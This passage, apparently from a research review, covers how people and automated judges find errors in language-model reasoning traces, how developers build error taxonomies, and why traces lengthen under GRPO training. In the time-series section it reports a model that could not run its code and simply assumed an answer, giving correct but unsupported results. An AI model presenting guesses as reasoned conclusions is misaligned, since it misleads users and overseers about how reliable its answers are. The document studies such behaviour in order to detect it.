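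- a general template for that type of problem, filled in with the details.

Out of 140 candidate problems, Lim and colleagues kept the 27 that GPT-5 answered correctly in all six formats. For nine of these, they planted a wrong calculation or a false premise in some of the traces. Each participant judged one of the nine problems in all six formats, in random order, with errors in only some formats. For each trace, participants could choose "No error", the number of the faulty step, or "I cannot determine".

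| Format | Noticed the planted error | Named the right step, among those who chose a step | False alarms on correct traces | Chose this format as the most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 3 of 50 |
| Plain step by step | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 11 of 50 |
| Several attempts | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 0 of 50 |
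| Plan and execution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 13 of 50 |
| Subproblems | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 11 of 50 |
| Template | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 7 of 50 |

Readers noticed between 92% and 96% of the errors in every format, but the formats differed clearly in how well readers could locate them. With plain reasoning, 21 of the 22 readers who chose a step chose the right one, compared with only 12 of 21 with a plan and its execution. The traces averaged fewer than four steps, so a random choice would have been right about a quarter of the time.

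The localisation percentages exclude readers who noticed a problem but could not say where it was, and readers who missed it. Among all readers who saw a trace with a planted error, 21 of 24 located the error in the plain format and 12 of 24 in the planned format.

Readers who found the faulty step often couldn't say what was wrong with it. Across the six formats, they chose the right step 109 times but the right description of the error, such as a wrong calculation or a wrong assumption, only 43 times. In the planned format, none of the 12 chose the right description. Confusion over the labels may explain some of this, since a false premise or a faulty assumption can look like a missing step to someone reading quickly. But a pupil who can point to the 10% line in the coat trace may not understand that the discount applies to the reduced price.

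The false-alarm rates are weaker evidence. Two readers raised false alarms in one format (7.7%) and five in another (19.2%), a difference that could easily be chance. The localisation result is harder to dismiss as chance, but the researchers planted errors in only six problems in each of the plain and planned formats. If a couple of the errors in the planned traces were unusually hard to locate, the planned format would look worse than it is.

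The experiment also made detection easier than it would be in practice. Each participant saw the same problem six times, so a reader could find an error by noticing that one version contradicted another. Someone reading a single trace from a chatbot can't make that comparison. The repetition may partly explain why Lim and colleagues' readers noticed almost every error while the readers of moral reasoning missed so many, although arithmetic slips are also easier to check than moral arguments.

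### What readers prefer and what helps them check

Plans were among the worst formats for finding the faulty step, but they were slightly more popular than any other format. Of the 50 participants, 13 chose plans and 11 chose plain reasoning. It is striking that participants didn't strongly prefer plain reasoning, given how much better they did with it.

Readers were partly right about what helped them. When Lim and colleagues asked which format made it easiest to detect incorrect steps, plain reasoning got the most votes, with 16. Subproblems got the most votes for showing where the reasoning went wrong, and 19 of the 21 readers who chose a step in that format chose correctly. But subproblems also had the highest false-alarm rate. Breaking a solution into many labelled parts may help people find a mistake, but it may also give them more places to suspect one.

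Showing any reasoning at all may make people feel less need to check a model's work. Lim and colleagues asked participants how likely they would be to verify the reasoning before using it for a real decision, on a scale from 1 (would definitely verify) to 5 (would not). Direct answers averaged 1.84, so people were inclined to check them. Every format that showed reasoning averaged between 2.30 and 2.64. These ratings are stated intentions about short, harmless problems.

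Developers have their own reasons for preferring some traces to others. They want traces that make good training material, and these may be unpleasant to read. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, fine-tuned four small models to answer questions about events that overlap in time. They used four kinds of text as the reasoning in the training examples:

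- the original traces of DeepSeek R1;
- short summaries of those traces by another model;
- explanations that the other model wrote afterwards;
- correct traces that a program had assembled from the relevant facts.

In three of the four models, the R1 traces produced the most accurate answers. The researchers then showed each kind of text to a separate group of 25 people, who read and rated five examples. The R1 traces averaged about 3.4 out of 5 on questions such as whether the reader could follow each step. The other three kinds scored between about 4.2 and 4.9, and the program's traces were the easiest to follow, although they were among the worst for training. Readers also found the R1 traces far more tiring, rating their mental demand 4.65 out of 5, compared with less than 3 for the rest.

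A developer who selects traces only for how well they train a model may therefore produce a model whose reasoning people struggle to read. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should train on whatever works and write explanations for people separately. Those explanations may then not match the text the model used.

Participants in this study didn't have to find errors, so it doesn't show that R1 traces are harder to check. Text that is harder to read isn't always harder to check. Lim and colleagues' participants rated subproblems among the hardest formats to understand, at 3.28 out of 5, but those who picked a step as faulty in that format were right almost as often as with plain reasoning. Researchers could test this directly by planting errors in raw R1 traces and in their summaries, then comparing how many people find them.

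### Confidence when a trace helps with a task

People usually read a trace for help with a question of their own, and they judge the reasoning only as a means to that, if they do so at all. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 American adults ten logical reasoning problems in the style of the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. One problem quotes Voltaire's remark "Common sense is not so common" and asks which of five statements most nearly parallels it. Each problem had an AI chat window beside it, which participants had to consult at least once before answering.

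The researchers chose problems on which the AI models got five out of ten right, so a participant who copied every answer could expect to score about 5. To do better, participants had to reject some of the model's wrong answers without rejecting too many of its correct ones. They did not have to mark errors, but recognising them could raise their score.

Participants saw the model's answer alone, a summary of its reasoning with the answer, or a full reasoning trace with the answer hidden behind a button.

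| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b | GPT-5 |
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate of their score | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

Fernandes and colleagues had predicted that both summaries and full traces would raise scores. Summaries made no difference, and people with full traces solved about 0.7 fewer problems than people who saw only answers. The full-trace group also overestimated their scores the most. Their estimates were almost identical to those of the answer-only group, so the larger gap comes entirely from doing worse without noticing.

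This is a failure of calibration, which is how well a person's confidence matches how often they are right. Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The average was between 81 and 83 in every group, but they were right only 55% to 62% of the time. Their confidence also barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer from the same participant, the right answer had the higher confidence rating 56% to 59% of the time, depending on the group. Guessing would give 50%.

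The Brier score measures both problems together. It is the squared difference between a person's confidence, as a fraction, and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), averaged over all the answers. An answer given with 80% confidence scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. The answer-only group averaged 0.289, the summary group 0.296 and the full-trace group 0.342, all worse than the 0.25 that someone would score by reporting 50% every time.

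The experiment can't separate the effect of the full trace from the effects of two other differences between the groups, the model and the button. OpenAI withholds GPT-5's full traces, so the researchers used gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model with open traces. It got the same number of problems right, but its mistakes may have been more persuasive or its explanations less clear. Fernandes and colleagues added the button so that people would read the trace and form their own view before they saw the answer. They argue that this should have helped, which would make the measured drop in performance an underestimate. That is plausible, but anyone who did not press the button had to find the answer in a long text.

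The comparison between summaries and answers has neither problem, because both groups used GPT-5 and saw the answer without pressing anything. The reasoning raised trust by 0.22 points on the five-point scale and left the scores unchanged. Extra trust with no gain in accuracy is a small harm in a test like this one, but hard to call a benefit of transparency.

Participants' descriptions of their methods help explain why the traces had so little effect. About 35% of the full-trace group mainly took their answers from the model, and one participant "just followed exactly what it suggested". Another 31% used the trace as a guide. Only 21% worked out their own answer and then checked it against the model's reasoning, compared with 29% of the summary group. Fernandes and colleagues therefore recommend that interfaces ask people for their own reasoning first. Their button already gave people the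 chance to think first, but most did not take it. Requiring people to write down an answer before seeing the trace might work better, but this would need its own test.

Researchers need to measure how critically people read, not just ask them. Participants who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their thinking when working with AI tended to overestimate their scores slightly more than the others.

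### Longer traces and expert readers

These results are hard to apply to the traces of current reasoning models, which can run to thousands of words. Lim and colleagues' readers raised false alarms on 7.7% of the plain traces, which had about four steps each, or roughly one false alarm for every 50 steps. At the same rate per step, readers would wrongly object to something in nearly two-thirds of sound 50-step traces. In practice they would probably start to skim, raising fewer false alarms and missing more errors, but nobody has measured this trade-off in these experiments.

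Readers of longer traces describe losing track. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), researchers asked people how they diagnose a model's reasoning. Participants called the traces long, repetitive and badly organised, and had trouble connecting premises to conclusions where the model corrected itself or followed several branches. One participant began with the plan, another went to the key assumptions, and a third looked for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. Many checked steps against a web search or their own knowledge. These reports do not show how many errors people missed.

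Reflection also makes it less clear what counts as finding the error. A long trace may contain a mistake, a passage that corrects it, and a second mistake that leads to the wrong answer. A reader who names the first mistake has found a real error, but not the cause of the wrong answer. Lim and colleagues avoided this problem by planting exactly one error in each trace. Researchers testing long traces would have to decide in advance whether readers should find the first wrong step or the one that caused the wrong answer.

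Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) examined the grade-school mathematics of Llama 2, a small model from 2023, and found that 67.1% of its failed traces contained no false equation. In those traces, the model had misread the question or followed the wrong plan. The coat trace contains an error of this kind. 10% of 80 is 8 and 60 − 8 = 52, so a reader who checks each sum will approve all of them. To find the mistake, the reader has to go back to the question and ask what the further 10% applies to. Newer models make different mistakes from Llama 2, but they also make fewer slips in simple arithmetic, so an even smaller share of their errors may be wrong calculations.

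Expert readers might do better, but these studies offer only hints because their participants were online workers and university students. In the LSAT experiment, the 39 people who had taken the real test before solved 5.56 problems on average, while the rest solved 5.95, but the group was small and having taken the test doesn't make someone an expert. The Munich researchers who read GPT-4's statistics feedback were experts in the subject, but no one had planted errors in it, so there is no way to tell how many they missed. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that later studies hire specialists to judge traces for scientific, mathematical and programming problems.

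The most informative experiment would give the same long traces to lecturers and first-year students, and include enough error-free traces to measure false alarms. Lecturers would probably catch more false facts and wrong methods, because they know the subject and can often solve the problem themselves. It is less clear whether they would catch more omissions, because someone who knows an argument well may fill in a missing step without noticing that it isn't on the page.

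## How do developers turn many traces into error patterns?

A developer may have thousands of traces and want to find the mistakes that recur, then learn whether a change gets rid of them. The developer collects failed and successful traces, marks the first wrong step in each, writes a short description of what went wrong, and groups the descriptions into named categories, called an error taxonomy. After counting the errors in each category, the developer changes the instructions, tools or training examples and reruns the same tests.

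### Collecting the traces

Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, applied most of these steps to traces about computer programs. They gave a model a short Python program and an input, and asked it to predict the output. The task suits a study of errors because anyone can run the program to get the right output and check what each line does.

The 427 programs came from two public test collections, and each program had 12 inputs. Five inputs were ordinary, five were extreme but valid, such as an empty list or a very large number, and two were invalid inputs that the model should have rejected. DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet each attempted all 5,124 combinations of program and input. Their accuracy ranged from 85% to 98%, depending on the model, the collection and the type of input. Together they failed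 1,716 of 20,496 attempts.

The models failed on 10.8% of the extreme inputs and 5.9% of the ordinary ones, a pattern that was visible before anyone read a trace. Sorting failures by type of question takes almost no effort, and a developer who does it first will know which traces to read.

The traces were text that the researchers' prompt had requested, in which each model wrote out how the program would run, with attention to its branches, loops and variables. For o4-mini, at least, this text cannot be the raw trace, because OpenAI withholds the raw trace.

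### Marking the first wrong step

Three of the researchers labelled the failed traces independently. They looked for the first program statement where each trace departed from what the program does, and recorded why the reasoning as a whole had gone wrong. Three colleagues then reviewed the labels, and the group settled disagreements by discussion. The paper does not report how often the labels matched before this discussion, so it is hard to tell how much the results depend on who did the labelling.

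Later mistakes often follow from the first one. In one trace, Gemini worked out 2 + 3 + 1 + (4/2) as 9 instead of 8, and several later values in the sequence were then wrong. A developer who counted every wrong value would record many errors where there was one. Checking only the last step would miss the error in the coat trace, where the last sum is correct.

Locating errors is much harder when no program can check each step. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, studied research agents, models that search the web and use other tools over many steps to answer a question. They collected 2,790 logs from three models on 465 tasks and divided each log into spans, or stretches of work on a single goal. Two language models proposed the spans that contained errors, and human experts checked each proposal against the log. The seven experts each spent more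 than 300 hours on this work.

The experts counted a span as an error only if it introduced or relied on a mistaken or unsupported judgement that affected the path to the answer. They did not count failed searches, tentative guesses or mistakes the agent recovered from. Developers need a similar rule for the false starts in reasoning traces.

One agent had to identify a snooker match from a list of clues and add up the points. In its first span it settled on the 2021 UK Championship final, before checking the clues about the players' scores. Six spans later it used the year Zhao Xintong turned professional to satisfy a clue about the losing player, although Zhao had won. Most of the simpler automated checkers marked only this contradiction. A developer who relied on them might add an instruction to check who won, but the agent would still choose matches too early.

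### Merging descriptions into categories

Abdollahi and colleagues built their taxonomy by open card sorting, which starts without a list of categories. They treated each failed trace as a card, grouped similar cards, named the groups, and then merged and redefined them until everyone agreed. The nine resulting categories cover 1,400 of the 1,424 failures on valid inputs.

| Category | What went wrong | Failed traces | Share |
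|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Wrong arithmetic, counting or number conversion | 670 | 47.9% |
| Indexing | Read the wrong part of a list or string | 127 | 9.1% |
| Misreported output | Reached the right result, then wrote a different one | 116 | 8.3% |
| Skipped statements | Left out steps that the program carries out | 113 | 8.1% |
| Lack of verification | Accepted a plausible claim without checking it | 99 | 7.1% |
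| Misread input | Misunderstood the input or its length | 97 | 6.9% |
| Control flow | Misjudged the condition of a branch or loop | 89 | 6.4% |
| Built-in functions | Got the behaviour of a Python function wrong | 55 | 3.9% |
| Hallucination | Invented a value or an error message | 34 | 2.4% |

Computation errors are by far the most common. The paper's summary lists control flow among the three most common categories, but it ranks seventh in the paper's counts. A developer who had dealt with arithmetic would do better to use the counts to decide what to fix next.

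A good error category suggests a fix. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest using a calculator for computation errors, and running a built-in function when the model misjudges what it does. Misreported outputs need a check on the final answer. In one trace, the model correctly built the string "aaayyyaba" but then reported "aaayyyaab". Comparing the answer with the last line of the working would catch that error, while more practice at reasoning about programs would probably do little to prevent it. A category such as "bad reasoning" would cover both this trace and Gemini's wrong sum without suggesting how to fix either.

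Card sorting takes a lot of reading, so other researchers have given part of the work to models. Wang, Feng and colleagues had three models explain in their own words why each marked span was wrong, which produced 4,631 short descriptions after cleaning. To reduce the risk of the most common errors crowding out the rest, the researchers split the descriptions into 58 batches, had a model propose ten categories for each batch, and merged the proposals in three rounds. People then combined categories that meant the same thing, such as "unsupported claim" and "unverified submission", and separated some that only looked alike, such as failing to check a source and relying on an unsuitable one. This left 18 types of error in six families.

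Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, replaced the human annotators with a panel of language models. Each model reads the problem and a trace with numbered steps, and independently lists the defects. For every defect it must give the step number, an explanation, a severity and a quotation from the trace. Another model then combines the lists, or a moderator leads the panel through a debate. The researchers used a panel of four models to examine three other models' traces on competition mathematics, then grouped the defects into eight broad categories with many subcategories.

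They present this taxonomy as a demonstration. They note that nobody has verified the panel's descriptions and that a second run could produce different categories. A developer could test for this by running the grouping twice and comparing the counts. If the second-largest category in one run is missing from the next, it is not a safe basis for a month's work.

In *PetriBench*, Koussios, Jäger and colleagues (2026) make the best argument for using models at this stage. They tested models on puzzles about Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules, and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to help build a taxonomy of failures and classify a sample of them. They argue that people form categories from the failures they can read and remember, so the categories may reflect only those cases. A model that has processed every failure should be less prone to this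 bias. But people still need to read some of the failures in each category, since a model can give a sensible name to errors that have little in common.

### Counting errors in successful traces

An error that is common in failed traces may be just as common in successful ones. In an invented example, a developer labels 100 traces in which a shop's assistant reached a wrong discounted price and 100 in which it reached the right one. In 40 of the failed traces, the model rounded a price to the nearest pound halfway through. In another 40, it took a second discount from the original price, as in the coat problem. The two errors look equally important until the developer checks how often each appears in the successful traces.

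| Invented error | Failed traces with it | Successful traces with it | Failure rate with the error | Failure rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds a price too early | 40 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 40 of 75 (53%) | 60 of 125 (48%) |
| Takes the second discount from the original price | 40 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 40 of 45 (89%) | 60 of 155 (39%) |

Early rounding explains little, because traces with it fail about as often as traces without it. The discount error is worth investigating. In the five successful traces that contain it, the model presumably noticed and corrected it.

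The failure rates in this table depend on the developer having read equal numbers of failed and successful traces. If the real assistant gets only one price in ten wrong, 1,000 traces would include 100 failures and 900 successes. If each error appeared in the same share of failures and the same share of successes as in the table, 40 of the 85 traces with the discount error would fail. That is 47% instead of nearly all of them, though still well above the assistant's overall failure rate of 10%. For early rounding, 40 of 355 would fail, or 11%, which is barely above the overall rate.

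Abdollahi and colleagues did not label successful traces, so the shares they report for each error type cannot show which errors distinguish failures from successes. This probably matters little for arithmetic errors, since a wrong sum in the middle of a program usually makes the output wrong. It may matter more for skipped statements, because a model that skips 50 repetitions of a simple loop will often still get the right result. Skipping could therefore be almost as common in successful traces.

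The same care applies to where errors occur. Just over half of the failures in the code study began at basic statements such as assignments and sums, but most lines in a short program are probably basic statements. Abdollahi and colleagues also attribute the larger number of failures in one collection to its harder programs, but that collection has 263 programs and the other has 164. On extreme inputs, the models failed at nearly the same rate in both, on 10.9% of attempts in the larger collection and 10.6% in the smaller one.

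Wang, Feng and colleagues corrected for this in their study of research agents. Searching took up more spans than any other activity, but only 2.9% of search spans contained an error, compared with 60.5% of spans in which the agent chose between candidates or committed to an answer. A developer who wants more reliable agents should therefore look first at how they commit to an answer.

Their labels also cover successful logs, 36.9% of which contained an error, compared with 97.3% of failed logs. The most common fault was a gap in the evidence, but logs with this fault failed less often than logs with any of several rarer faults, such as fixing on one candidate too early or searching among the wrong candidates.

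Another reason to label successful traces is that a right answer can rest on faulty steps. Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?*, designed their taxonomy to catch such cases. They asked two models multiple-choice questions about series of measurements, for instance whether two series rise and fall together. Some versions of the models could read the numbers, some could only analyse them by writing Python code, and some could do both. A language model judge then filled in a questionnaire about every answer, including the correct ones.

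One model that could use only code never got its program to run, so it wrote that it would "assume that the correlation is positive" and chose that answer. With three options, such a guess is right about one time in three. Models with access only to code based 6.4% of their answers on something other than code. Of these answers, 42% were correct, but the judge found insufficient evidence behind 92%, so at least 34% were both correct and poorly supported. A developer who read only failed traces would miss these correct answers, although the model would probably fail on similar questions where its guess was wrong.

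Lucky guesses can be common on the Petri net puzzles. Half of the puzzles have yes-or-no answers, so a model that guessed on every one would score about 25% overall. On the hardest puzzles, many models scored close to that. Koussios and colleagues classified only wrong answers, so their taxonomy leaves out lucky guesses.

Wang, Singh and colleagues ran their panel on 1,920 mathematics traces by Nemotron 3 Super, an open model from Nvidia. The model got 80% of the answers right. The panel reported at least one real defect in 877 traces, 505 of which had reached the right answer. Severe defects were a much better sign of failure, averaging 0.17 per trace for right answers and 2.31 for wrong ones. No person checked these reports, so some of the defects in successful traces may be false alarms.

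### Testing whether a fix works

An error pattern becomes useful when a developer acts on it and the failures decrease. Abdollahi and colleagues tried this with a random sample of 439 computation errors. For each one, they wrote and ran a line of Python to get the right value, gave the model that value along with the sound part of its reasoning, and asked it to continue. The models still got 181 wrong, so the method corrected about 59%. If the sample is typical, correcting computation errors this way would remove a little over a quarter of all the failures in the taxonomy.

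Some models ignored the value they received, some made a different mistake later, and some had already misjudged a loop or branch. Assigning each trace to a single category therefore has limits, because a trace that the researchers had filed under computation could contain another error that would have made the answer wrong anyway.

The 58% probably overstates what a calculator would achieve in a real product. People found the faulty sums by hand and wrote in the correct ones, but in a product the model would have to recognise for itself when to use the calculator. The researchers also did not test how many answers would improve if they simply asked again. Models do not always write the same thing twice, so some of the 439 answers might have come out right on a second attempt.

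Wang, Singh and colleagues ran a better-controlled test. They asked Nemotron to re-solve the problems behind its 877 flagged traces from the beginning. In one version, they gave it its old trace and the numbers of the suspect steps. In the other, they added the panel's explanation of each defect and its severity.

| Feedback to the model | Correct after the retry | Wrong answers put right | Right answers spoiled |
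|---|---|---|---|
| Step numbers only | 624 of 877 (71.2%) | 146 of 372 | 27 of 505 |
| Step numbers, explanation and severity | 668 of 877 (76.2%) | 181 of 372 | 18 of 505 |

The explanations helped, since both versions pointed to the same steps. It is unclear how much of the remaining gain came from the step numbers, because this study also had no retry without feedback. The last column of the table is just as important to a developer, because any change can break answers that used to be right. A test that reruns only the failures, as in the code study, cannot detect this.

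A fair test therefore runs the old and new versions on the same questions, including those the old version answered correctly, and then labels the new failures too. It should also include questions the developer did not use to find the pattern, because an instruction written after reading 40 traces about coats may work only for coats. If the error disappears and scores rise, the developer has learned that the change works, but not whether the mistake in the traces had caused the wrong answers.

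### How closely automated judges match people

Labeling 100,000 traces by hand is impractical, so developers use automated judges for large counts. Wang, Singh and colleagues compared their judge's labels with human labels on two sets of traces. Hard2Verify has 200 solutions to advanced competition problems, with about nine steps each. DeltaBench has more than 1,200 longer traces on science, mathematics, coding and general reasoning.

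Their score combines the share of wrong steps a judge marks with the share of sound steps it leaves unmarked, and is low if either share is low. A judge that marked half of all steps at random would score 50, and one that agreed with people on every step would score 100.

| Judge | Hard2Verify | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 | 61.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| Best of three copies of gpt-oss-120b | 69.3 | 55.7 |
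| The three copies after a debate | 82.3 | 61.5 |

The best judges are good enough to count errors in short mathematical solutions, provided that people check a sample, but they do little better than chance on the longer traces. This weakens the case for the panel's mathematical taxonomy, because Nemotron's traces averaged about 154 steps.

Single judges mostly fail by missing errors. Opus 4.6 found only 62.5% of the wrong steps on Hard2Verify, although most of the steps it marked were wrong. Using three copies of the same model helps because each marks different steps. Pooling all the steps they marked gave most of the improvement, while majority voting worked badly because the copies seldom marked the same step. Running three copies of gpt-oss-120b on the 200 solutions cost $12.35, compared with $79.13 for Opus.

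These scores measure agreement about where the errors are. Wang, Singh and colleagues did not test whether people would accept the judges' explanations, which a taxonomy depends on. Human readers who find a faulty step often describe the fault wrongly, and models may do the same.

Finding the first error is even harder. Wang, Feng and colleagues tested this on 1,000 of their research logs, which averaged about 12 spans. Four models that read each log and listed its errors identified the first one correctly in 10% to 16% of cases. The researchers then had the models list every claim the agent made, check each claim against the evidence in the log, and trace which later steps relied on it. This raised accuracy to between 20% and 24%, but no model exceeded 12% on the 400 hardest logs. Developers can use such models to find suspicious stretches of a log, but they still need human readers to produce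 statistics about where errors begin.

Rechtorík and colleagues report better agreement, but on a smaller test. Their judge, gpt-oss-120b, matched human labels on 90.3% of the questionnaire items for 36 answers. They tried five versions of the judge on the same 36 answers and kept the best, which probably inflates the result a little. Several of the errors on the questionnaire were also very rare. If an error occurs in 2% of traces, a judge that never reports it agrees with people 98% of the time.

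Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. It is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The two researchers who labelled the 36 answers had a kappa of 0.565, which is usually considered moderate. The categories are therefore part of the difficulty, and a judge cannot match people more closely than the people match one another. When two people disagree this often, the developer should define the categories more precisely before counting anything.

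### Samples, labels and blind spots

Small samples miss rare errors. If an error causes 5% of failures, a random sample of 30 failed traces will miss it about a fifth of the time. A large sample can also be narrow. Nemotron's 1,920 traces came from only 30 problems, with 64 attempts at each, so a few difficult problems could have produced most of the errors. In the time-series study, the first categories came from one model's wrong answers, and the researchers then had to add and rearrange categories by hand to cover other behaviour.

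Giving each trace one label hides errors that occur together. Rechtorík and colleagues allowed several labels, and found that when a model with access to code chose the wrong method, the judge also reported a misread result in 95% of cases and an unjustified assumption in 85%. With a single label, annotators would have had to choose one of the three, and might have chosen differently from each other. A developer can record the first error as the main label and list the rest separately.

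Fixed categories cause a different problem, because a judge with a questionnaire can report only what is on it. The time-series questionnaire offered five named strategies and "other". When models looked for anomalies using only the raw numbers, the judge put 33% of their answers under "other", which is a large enough share to be a reason to reread the traces. Even a good list can go out of date, because a new model may make mistakes that its predecessor never made. The four models in the code study, for instance, are more than a year old.

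A judge may also miss errors because it tends to make the same ones as the model it checks. In the time-series study, gpt-oss-120b judged its own answers and another model's. The researchers argue that its agreement with people makes a bias towards its own work unlikely, but 36 examples are too few to rule one out. A model that takes a further 10% discount off the original price will approve the coat trace, which makes the same mistake. Three copies of that model would probably approve it too. Wang, Singh and colleagues avoided the most obvious form of this problem by keeping the models that wrote the traces off the panel.

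Showing the judge the correct answer helps it detect such errors but can also bias it. Rechtorík and colleagues gave their judge the correct answer to every question. It reported an unsuitable strategy in 1,147 answers by models that had only the raw numbers, and 88% of those answers were wrong. Access to the correct answers may have led the judge to fault some strategies because they had failed. A developer could hide the correct answers from the judge for part of the sample and see whether the counts change.

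### When the provider shows only summaries

Most of this work assumes that the developer can read the full traces, which is partly why Rechtorík and colleagues used open models in their main experiments. Developers who get only summaries can label those, but should treat the error counts as minimums because a summary may leave out mistakes.

If the model uses tools, the developer usually has a better record. The research logs came from three such models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Experts could locate errors from the searches, retrieved pages and intermediate conclusions alone. A developer whose shopping assistant calls a price calculator can see exactly which numbers the model sent it.

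The developer can also ask the model to include its working in the answer, as Abdollahi and colleagues did. For the coat, the model could fill in the price after the first discount, the amount to which the second discount applies, and the final price. If the second field contained £80, the developer would know where the error was. Asking for these intermediate results is safer than asking for the model's internal reasoning, which some models may refuse to reproduce. The model may have reached its answer in some other way, but the developer can still check the working for mistakes.

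Wrong answers are informative even when the model's working isn't available. An answer of £52 suggests that the model took both discounts from £80, and £60 suggests that it forgot the second one. A developer can write test questions so that each likely mistake leads to a different wrong answer, then vary one feature at a time. Koussios and colleagues similarly varied the size of the relevant part of each Petri net separately from the amount of irrelevant detail, and measured how accuracy fell.

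Error patterns differ between models. In the code study, computation errors made up 57% of the labelled failures for o4-mini and 39% for Gemini, while skipped statements accounted for 14% of Claude's failures and 4% of Gemini's. Traces from an open model can help a developer draft the error categories, but the counts have to come from the model in the product.

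## What does it mean when reasoning gets longer during training?

Length became a standard measure of reasoning in January 2025, when DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeek-R1-Zero model wrote steadily longer responses during reinforcement learning while its answers improved. The growth may have meant that the model was learning to reason more deeply, as many researchers thought, but responses can also get longer because of the formula that updates the model, the limit on response length, or a reward that doesn't penalize padding.

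### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero curve

DeepSeek wanted to see whether reinforcement learning alone could make a model reason, so it skipped supervised fine-tuning and started from a pretrained model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions at every training step. Regardless of its length, a response earned one reward for a correct final answer and an equally weighted one for putting its reasoning and answer between the required tags.

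Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses to the training questions also grew longer on average. Nearly all of that growth was in the reasoning trace, because the model wrote little after it except the final answer. DeepSeek described the increase in length as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". The model also began to write "wait" and similar words more often.

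Longer traces might well help, since they give the model more intermediate results to build on and more chances to correct a mistake. On a set of 2024 competition problems, the finished DeepSeek-R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, solved 24.7% with 711 output tokens. When DeepSeek let GPT-4o answer each problem 16 times and took the most common answer, GPT-4o used more tokens than R1 and barely improved. The 16 attempts couldn't build on one another as the steps of a single trace can. But R1 and GPT-4o differ in much more than output length, so this comparison can't show how much length contributed.

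At least part of the growth in R1-Zero's response length came from a change DeepSeek made to the token limit. Until step 8,200, the model could write at most 32,768 tokens per response. DeepSeek then doubled the limit, and both length and performance jumped. A response that hits the limit before it reaches an answer gets no accuracy reward, even if its reasoning was sound up to that point. A higher limit lets more responses finish, which can raise length and scores together even if the model has learned nothing new.

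### How GRPO can lengthen wrong answers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argued that some of the growth may come from the training algorithm. DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same question and makes the better ones more likely. In the version that Liu and colleagues analyse, training tries to maximise the following quantity, averaged over all questions:

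```
J  = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min( rᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(rᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ )

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)
```

- G is the number of responses to the question, which was 16 for R1-Zero.
- |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in response i, including the final answer.
- rᵢₜ is the probability that the model now gives to token t of response i, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the response.
- clip keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a setting that limits how far one update can move the model.
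- Rᵢ is the reward for response i, here 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- Aᵢ, the advantage, is how far that reward lies above or below the group's average, measured in standard deviations.

Training makes every token in a response more likely if the response's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The term 1/|oᵢ| divides each response's total by its length in tokens.

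Suppose a model answers the coat problem four times. Two responses reach £54 and earn a reward of 1. The other two reach £52 and earn 0, one after 100 tokens and one after 1,000. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the right answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1.

| Wrong response | Advantage | GRPO's penalty on each token | Penalty on each token after the correction |
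|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | −1 | 1/100 = 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 tokens | −1 | 1/1,000 = 0.001 | 0.0005 |

The two responses are equally wrong, but GRPO penalises each token of the short one ten times as heavily. Over many updates, the model learns to avoid short wrong answers much more strongly than long ones, so its wrong answers tend to get longer.

For correct answers, the same division favors shorter responses, because each token of a short response gets a larger boost. If this bias contributes to the growth in length, the growth should appear mainly in wrong answers, and an average over all responses would hide that pattern.

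Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, and found the same division in all of them. PPO's published formula does not include this division. Researchers who had reproduced R1-Zero's growth with PPO had therefore not avoided the problem by using a different algorithm.

Whether the bias affected R1-Zero is less certain. Liu and colleagues took their formula from the 2024 paper that introduced GRPO, but *DeepSeek-R1* gives a version that treats each response as a single unit and doesn't divide by its length. Code doesn't always match the published formula, as the PPO implementations show, so we can't tell from the equations alone how DeepSeek trained the model.

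### The correction and its effect

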